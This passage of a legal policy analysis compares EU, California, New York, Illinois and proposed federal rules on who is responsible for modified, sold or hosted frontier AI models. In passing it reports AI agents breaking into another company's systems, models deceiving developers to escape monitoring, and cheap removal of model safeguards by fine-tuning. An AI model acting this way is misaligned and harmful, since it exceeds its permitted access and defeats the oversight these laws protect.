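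This test is better targeted than the one-third threshold, but it would probably miss a company that weakens safeguards by accident, because a company that doesn't test its model has no reason to believe anything has gone wrong. One remedy would be to require every company that modifies a frontier model commercially to run a short set of standard safety tests before release. The original developer could supply the tests, so small firms wouldn't have to design their own.

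Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a compute threshold but combine it with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They propose that the original provider test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test the modified version in the setting where people will use it. Small firms would get simpler ways to comply, and a public database would list models and their modifications. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also treats fine-tuners as a separate group with their own duties.

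The strongest argument against a lower threshold is the burden on thousands of small firms whose changes are mostly harmless. Williams and colleagues also concede that there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though this may be partly because harm is difficult to trace to a modification. But the burden would depend on which duties the modifier takes on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a model provider's obligations are manageable. This seems right for a few pages of documentation, but not for the full systemic-risk duties, which a firm of ten people couldn't perform. Under the EU's rule, anyone who modifies a frontier model takes on either all of these duties or none, so the Commission could hardly have set a low threshold. It could set a lower one if smaller changes carried lighter duties.

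### Article 25: a stricter rule for high-risk systems

The Act treats modifiers more strictly if they work on AI *systems* with high-risk uses, such as hiring. Article 25 makes a company the provider of such a system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. According to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a contract can allocate the duties differently.
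- It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on computing power. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A company that knows its system will keep learning can describe the expected changes in advance, so that they don't count as substantial. This gives the company that sells the system a reason to make the original assessment broad.

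CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and writes a prompt that makes it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't trained anything. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its personnel staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs. Hospital E could also become a provider by setting up D's general-purpose system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, a use the Act lists as high-risk. E would then have more duties for its prompt than D has under the rules on models for 4×10²⁵ FLOP of further training.

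When someone else becomes the provider of a modified system, the original provider no longer has that role for it. But the original provider must still cooperate closely and hand over the necessary information, as Bluenote Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The guidelines on models contain no similar duty to help a modifier that crosses the one-third threshold, although such a modifier may need the help more.

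Article 25 also leaves a gap when an update to one AI system affects others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risks of an operation, and its score feeds into a second that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that monitors patients afterwards. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate. This isn't a substantial modification, but the other two systems were tested with the old scores and may now perform worse. Nobody has modified those two systems, so a rule about modifications can't make anyone responsible for the change.

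These provisions will have little effect until the duties for high-risk systems apply. Under the Digital Omnibus, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission is still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Liability as a manufacturer

A company that modifies a model without becoming its provider may still have to compensate people the model injures. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends manufacturers' strict liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product, including software, outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.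 The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

A modification is substantial under the directive if EU or national product safety rules treat it as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Removing a model's safeguards could easily meet this test, even if it took little computing power.

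Hacker and Holweg want a company to become a new manufacturer under the directive if, and only if, it becomes a new provider under the AI Act. This would make the law more predictable. But it would be a mistake for courts to borrow the Commission's one-third threshold, because most companies that made a model more dangerous would then escape liability as manufacturers. Aligning the two regimes works better with the risk-based test that Hacker and Holweg propose. In any case, the Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

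Suppose D's version gives a doctor at hospital E bad advice and a patient is injured. If D's training was a substantial modification, the patient can claim from D without proving that D was careless. D has a defence if it can show that the defect lies in a part of the product its modification didn't affect. This would be hard to show for a model, because further training can change parameters throughout it. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model and giving it the same inputs. If the copy gives the same bad advice, the fault was probably there before D modified the model.

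The patient may also be able to claim from B, which made the original model. Under the directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. If their contract allowed D's changes, B might therefore remain responsible for them, and D could argue that it isn't a manufacturer. It is uncertain whether publishing weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them would count as consent. If it did, B could be liable for changes made by companies it doesn't know about.

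The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who uploads a modified model without charge would normally not be liable under it. A company that builds the student's model into a commercial product can't rely on this exemption.

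## California, New York and Illinois: whoever trained the model

The American states that regulate frontier models place the legal duties on the company that trained the model, whatever name the model later carries. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides them first.

California had already tried a stricter approach. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If it used less, the result was only a *derivative* of the original model, as was an unmodified copy. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to assess whether the model or its derivatives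 could cause or enable a disaster such as mass casualties, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

In the earlier example, D's 4×10²⁵ FLOP of further training is above SB 1047's threshold and would probably cost more than $10 million. D would therefore have been responsible for its own version under SB 1047, although it isn't under the EU's one-third indicator.

Critics objected that a company couldn't control what others did with its weights once it had published them. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It relies mainly on disclosure and has no rule on derivatives.

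### Who is a frontier developer?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner.

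A trained the model in the example, so A is a frontier developer. Its parent company, B, released the model under B's name, but B is a frontier developer only if it "initiated" the training. The law doesn't define this word, but it would naturally cover a parent that ordered its subsidiary to train a model, or a bank that hired a specialist firm to do so. The law could therefore bind both A and B, whereas the EU would hold only B responsible. The law doesn't specify how two developers of one model should divide the work of complying.

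The rule on affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no income. But the rule only affects the revenue calculation, so the parent company doesn't itself become a frontier developer merely because its revenue makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, because the definition covers anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power. Some duties begin only when the company *deploys* the model, which in California means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

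This wording leaves a small gap. If A hands the model to its parent company, B, and only B releases it, A could argue that B isn't a third party and so A never deployed the model. B would have to publish the required report if it had initiated the training, but not if it only owned the rights. A court would probably treat the release as A's own to avoid this result.

Soon after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. From 2027, a state department must report annually on whether the law's thresholds are still suitable.

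### What the two classes must do

Every frontier developer in California must:

- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
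- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- not punish safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved;
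- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

In California, New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while having hardly any revenue. It would have to publish a transparency report, but California couldn't fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so. An employee it punished for whistleblowing could still sue.

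### How New York and Illinois differ

The original version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models that a company distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such a rule would include some of the "student" models that can fall below the EU's threshold.

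Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text. The compromise, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the first version and replaced it with one that largely follows California's law and omits the prohibition and the rule on distillation.

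The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copies most of California's definitions and duties. The states differ mainly in how they check on developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
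| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| New filing when a model's ownership changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties are low for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the first version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

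In New York and Illinois, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's main owners and three people officials can contact. Each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and large developers share the cost of running the registration scheme. California has no such list, so its officials must work out who has trained a model above the threshold.

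Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to placate opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

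In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a broken commitment could be a violation. But the accusation came from an outside group, which could only compare what OpenAI had promised with what OpenAI had published.

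In Illinois, the developer will have to give an auditor its unredacted documents. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor will then report on whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The audit checks whether the developer follows the framework it wrote, so a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass.

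### Does another company's training count?

Many companies will modify a frontier model without having trained one from scratch. Whether the state laws bind them depends on a clause in SB 53 about computing power. The total computing power counted for a model must include "computing for the original training run" and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause doesn't specify whether the original run still counts if a different company carried it out.

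If it counts towards D's total, D is at 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP and is a frontier developer. If D counts only its own 4×10²⁵ FLOP, it is well below the threshold.

The wording gives some support to counting everything. The clause includes the original training run without limiting it to the developer's own, and the words "the developer applies" seem to describe only the later modifications. A "preceding foundation model" could easily be somebody else's. The law's purpose also supports counting everything, since D's version may be as dangerous as A's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as cumulative, though it doesn't address two unrelated companies.

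The best argument against this comes from the definition of a frontier developer, which requires more than having trained a frontier model. It adds that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and D has used only 4×10²⁵ FLOP. If A's computing counted as D's, these words would add little, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition. Supporters of the broad reading could reply that the words cover unfinished training runs, but that explains only "intends to use", not "has used".

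Under the broad reading, someone who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would also become a frontier developer, even though the legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The requirement that a modification be "material" might exclude the most trivial cases, but it is vague. SB 1047 dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 lacks.

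The two definitions fit together best if the total computing from all companies determines whether something is a frontier *model*, and a person's own computing determines whether that person is a frontier *developer*. D's version would then be a frontier model, but D would have no duties for it.

This reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 3×10²⁵, the total of 1.1×10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be its developer. The European Commission can close the similar gap in the EU's rules by designating the model, but SB 53 gives California officials no comparable power.

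New York uses the same words as California, but Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. D has a weaker case in Illinois because those specifications include the original training run and the Illinois definition omits the words "the person has used". D could still argue that it didn't use A's computing power to train anything.

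None of this affects Cursor's Composer 2. Training its base model, Kimi K2.5, took very roughly 6×10²⁴ FLOP, judging by the model's published size and the amount of training data. Cursor's own training used more compute than that, but the total is still only about a quarter of the American threshold.

### When a model changes hands

In the variant of the example where company F buys all rights in the model after its release, the first version of the RAISE Act would fairly clearly have transferred the duties to F. Under that version, if a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer" from that point on.

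The clause appears to cover any seller, because it refers to "a person", which the act defines to include companies of every kind. It comes directly after an exemption for universities doing academic research, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes it as part of that exemption. On this view, the clause was meant for a university that trained a model, owed no duties for it, and then sold it to a company. That may well be why the legislators put it there.

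The clause was also easy to avoid because it applied only if the seller kept none of the rights. A seller that kept a licence to use the model would have stayed responsible for it while the buyer controlled it. The clause also didn't require the seller to hand over its test results and training records. In the US, by contrast, a company that buys an approved drug must obtain the drug's file.

The 2026 amendment kept the university exemption but removed the clause that made a buyer the developer. The law now only requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred. Illinois has the same requirement.

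The statement required by this rule must identify the developer, its owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to name the buyer. Officials in both states can ask for further information, and the buyer's name would be an obvious addition. The duty to file also applies only to large frontier developers, and F isn't one if it has never trained a frontier model. Both laws allow a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. That might include F, but neither law defines a large frontier model, and F could reasonably argue that it can't be fined for omitting a filing it never had to make.

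SB 53 doesn't mention sales at all, so the answer in California depends on the general definitions.

The seller, A, probably remains bound, at least on paper, because it "has trained" the model and selling it doesn't change that. But A's duties concern "its" frontier models, which could mean the models it trained or the ones it still owns. If they are the ones it still owns, A's duties for this model end with the sale. Even if they are the ones it trained, A may have little to do, because it must report only the incidents it discovers, and after the sale F has the customers and the usage data.

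Under SB 53, the buyer is bound only if it is already a frontier developer. Suppose the buyer, F, is a rival AI lab that has trained its own frontier model. F must publish a transparency report before deploying any new frontier model, and the text doesn't limit this duty to models F trained itself. If F is a large developer, its safety framework must cover its frontier models, which would naturally include one it had bought. If F is instead a bank or an investment fund, it has no duties under SB 53, even though it can do everything with the model that the lab could. A sale between two labs might therefore leave both bound, while a sale to a fund might leave only the seller bound, even though the seller no longer controls the model.

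If A hasn't yet released the model, selling it to F can count as deployment, because the sale makes the model available to a third party. A would then have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale. But if F is buying an unfinished model mainly to develop it further, the exception for development may apply. F could later release the finished model without a report if F's own training had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

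If the buyer acquires the company instead of the model, A remains the same legal person with the same duties, as Anysphere did when SpaceX bought it. The new owner's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a purchase can turn a small frontier developer into a large one.

### Why bind the trainer?

The company that trained a model usually knows the most about it, because it chose the data, ran the tests and saw the versions that failed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, accepts this as a reason to let frontier companies design their own safety measures, as long as they disclose the evidence and the government can check it. The argument is weaker once D has changed the model.

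The other reason is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. A thief could steal the weights, or the company could give the model too much freedom in its own research. California avoids the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models by starting with training. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

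Pho reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California concluded that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law applied to the right company at the right time, but its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

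OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would fix the definition but would not change who must comply.

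Singer and colleagues also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect California to need to address AI that fully automates AI research, which would make the period before release even more important. But they treat which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices left for implementation.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, is also fairly positive about the state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and elsewhere taking the same approach.

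Bailey's colleague Bronwyn Howell is more sceptical of concentrating on the trainer. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that frontier developers can't and shouldn't have to manage AI's risks alone, and that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much. This is right about many everyday harms. A health regulator is better placed than A to judge whether hospital E should rely on D's model for a diagnosis. But the regulator can't protect anyone from a model still inside A's laboratory, and the hospital may not know that such a model exists.

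## The FRONTIER Act and the proposal to regulate companies instead of models

The state laws determine coverage first by the computing power used to train a model, and then by the size of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose starting with the company. Under *entity-based regulation*, the law covers a company because of a feature of the company itself, such as how much it spends on AI research, and the rules apply to its conduct as a whole. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, adopts part of this idea and would also override much of what the states have done.

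### The case for starting with the company

Training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, and the compute used for that reasoning doesn't count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

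Compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, it is also unclear whether all of that use counts as training. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could pick whatever method keeps them below the threshold. In California, it is also unclear whether company D must count company A's training.

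Some dangers come from how a company operates or from how its models work together. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other, though weaker, has unpublished knowledge about making biological weapons. A law that regulates each model separately could miss these dangers. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

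Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law often regulates the bank and not just its products. By contrast, they argue, what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous. This contrast is a little overdrawn, since the company authorised to sell a drug must keep collecting reports of side effects for as long as it sells the drug. But a hosted AI model does change far more often than a drug does.

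Regulating companies instead of models also makes it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the proposal, a covered company would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Presumably this would include models it had bought from somebody else.

The paper's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. In 2025, the paper estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

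### What a spending test misses

A company might split its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that American law already treats related companies as one in areas such as banking and bankruptcy, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

A small company could train a dangerous model. If powerful methods spread, models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, but they argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules and that society would have to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

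Modifiers and buyers can also fall outside a spending test. D may spend far less than $1 billion, and the experiments reviewed by Williams and colleagues show that removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Company F, which buys the finished model, might be an investment fund that pays several billion dollars for it. But F wouldn't be covered, because the sample definition requires an activity "intended to develop or train" a model, and buying one doesn't qualify.

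Spending is therefore also a proxy. It is a good way to identify companies that can afford heavy duties, but not who controls a particular model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid test that would cover a company if it had trained at least one model above a compute threshold and also spent enough money. They think this partly model-based test could be a sensible intermediate step, and the FRONTIER Act uses such a test for its heavier duties.

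### Three classes of developer

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day, and lists no later action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

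The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a *frontier developer* much as the states do, as one that trained a model or initiated its training, and keeps their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties depend on the size of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Class | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
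| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

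Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

A start-up that spends billions on training and has modest sales would count as large under the bill, but not under California's $500 million revenue test. A lab that had raised billions and sold nothing would still avoid the heavier duties, because a developer must meet both of the bill's conditions to count as large. It could be fined for breaking the basic rules, however, because the bill's penalties apply to every frontier developer, whereas the states can fine only large ones. The bill's fines are up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

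The bill also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. California concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the bill, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

Every class still depends on the compute threshold, so the bill keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise. A company that spent $20 billion a year but trained only models just below 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Department of Commerce, could raise the threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

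The definition of an affiliate may also need fixing. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", and doesn't mention direct control. In the earlier example, B is A's parent company. If B holds its shares in A directly, it isn't A's affiliate on a literal reading. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it can affect a company's class.

### Licensed verifiers

Under the bill, as in Illinois, a large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A very large developer must also hire an *independent verification organisation*, a federally licensed private body. This verifier judges whether the company's framework, governance and monitoring are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The assessment also covers models the company uses only internally. This requirement comes closer than any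 other part of the bill to regulating a company's conduct as a whole.

The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether the plan is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

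A verifier may hire a specialist for part of an assessment. The specialist then takes on all the verifier's duties for that part, while the verifier stays responsible for the whole assessment. This combines the American and European rules on contractors in drug trials. The same arrangement would suit an AI developer that hires another company to do its safety testing.

The government can revoke the licence of a verifier that approves inadequate safeguards. But people injured in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

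### Who must obey an emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

The order must name a frontier developer, but it also binds:

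- the developer's affiliates;
- the successors and assigns of the developer and its affiliates, meaning those who take over their business or rights;
- anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with any of them in the restricted activity.

Anyone bound by the order could be fined up to $10 million for each day of a violation, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

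Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers every version of the model made by altering the weights. It also covers models developed later that are trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, which would include many distilled "student" models.

This is the only part of the bill that clearly applies to anyone other than the companies that train frontier models. How it affects the host, the modifier and the buyer depends largely on how each got the model.

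Host C has no testing or reporting duties, because it hasn't trained anything. If it serves the model under a contract with B, it would have to stop once it knew about an order against A and B. But if A published the weights and C downloaded them, C wouldn't obviously be acting in concert with anyone. The phrase "in concert" resembles wording in the federal rule on injunctions, which generally don't bind people who act independently.

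An order against A would cover modifier D's version of the model but would not necessarily bind D. If D had a contract with B, it would probably have to obey. If D had downloaded the weights, the order might not bind it, even though D runs the model. The Secretary could issue a separate order against D only if D were itself a frontier developer.

D's status again depends on whether A's computing power counts towards D's total. The bill copies the states' ambiguous wording, in a version close to that of Illinois. It is also confusing because the total includes computing for any "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights, and this needs hardly any computing.

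An order from the Secretary against the seller would probably bind buyer F as an assign. But before issuing one, the Secretary must find that a frontier developer's own activity creates the danger. If A and B have stopped using the model and F is an investment fund that runs it recklessly, there may be no developer activity to suspend. F wouldn't have the ordinary duties either. A large developer must renew its registration when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, but as in New York and Illinois, this doesn't make the buyer responsible.

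The emergency power would also be exclusive. No federal official, including the President, could use another law to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could limit the use of laws such as export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the protection would apply only to frontier developers, so the government could still use any other applicable law against F.

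### Why the states would lose some rules and keep others

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. California's whistleblower protection would probably also remain in force, because it falls outside the three areas.

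The sponsors want one national standard for developers, and they want to override state laws only where the federal law does the same job. This division makes practical sense because A trains one model for the entire country, so separate state reports and audits would mostly duplicate one another. Hospital E uses the model in one place, under state rules on subjects such as consumer protection and privacy. The bill contains no rules for hospitals, so overriding those state laws too would leave nothing in their place.

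But it makes the same mistake with some developers. For overriding state law, it defines a developer as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless the entity is solely a deployer. This is much broader than the definition of a frontier developer. F owns a model and D has trained one, so California couldn't make either report serious incidents, even if federal law didn't require them to. Congress could fix this by overriding state duties only for companies that have the corresponding federal ones.

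C's position is less clear. The bill doesn't define "deployer", but it defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, as California's law does. Under that definition, C is solely a deployer, and states could still regulate it.

Pre-emption was already controversial in the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft from which the bill developed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it harmful overall. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the pre-emption would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, 2026). The draft's pre-emption would have lasted three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill confines pre-emption to the three areas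 but sets no expiry date for it, so Carson's objection still applies to the rules on frontier developers.

### A stricter blueprint and a weaker bill

In August 2026, ARI published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover companies that have trained or are training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan has no revenue test, so a well-funded lab with no products would have the same duties as its competitors.

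ARI's proposal would require each company to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. The FRONTIER Act requires three named contacts, but the main one only has to receive inquiries. ARI's officer is closer to the qualified person who runs a drug company's safety monitoring in the EU. ARI doesn't propose personal penalties for the officer.

Government examiners would check the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could join later, but the government itself would always decide whether a framework was adequate. ARI would deny verifiers immunity from lawsuits once the government relied mainly on their work. An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

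Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. ARI's plan binds the company that trained the model, so it leaves the same doubts about D and F as the FRONTIER Act, but unlike the Act, it would let a state resolve them with its own law. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It isn't yet a bill, and ARI says its support for any legislation will depend on the wording.

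On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

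*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, which Bullock expects would lead them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. States would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

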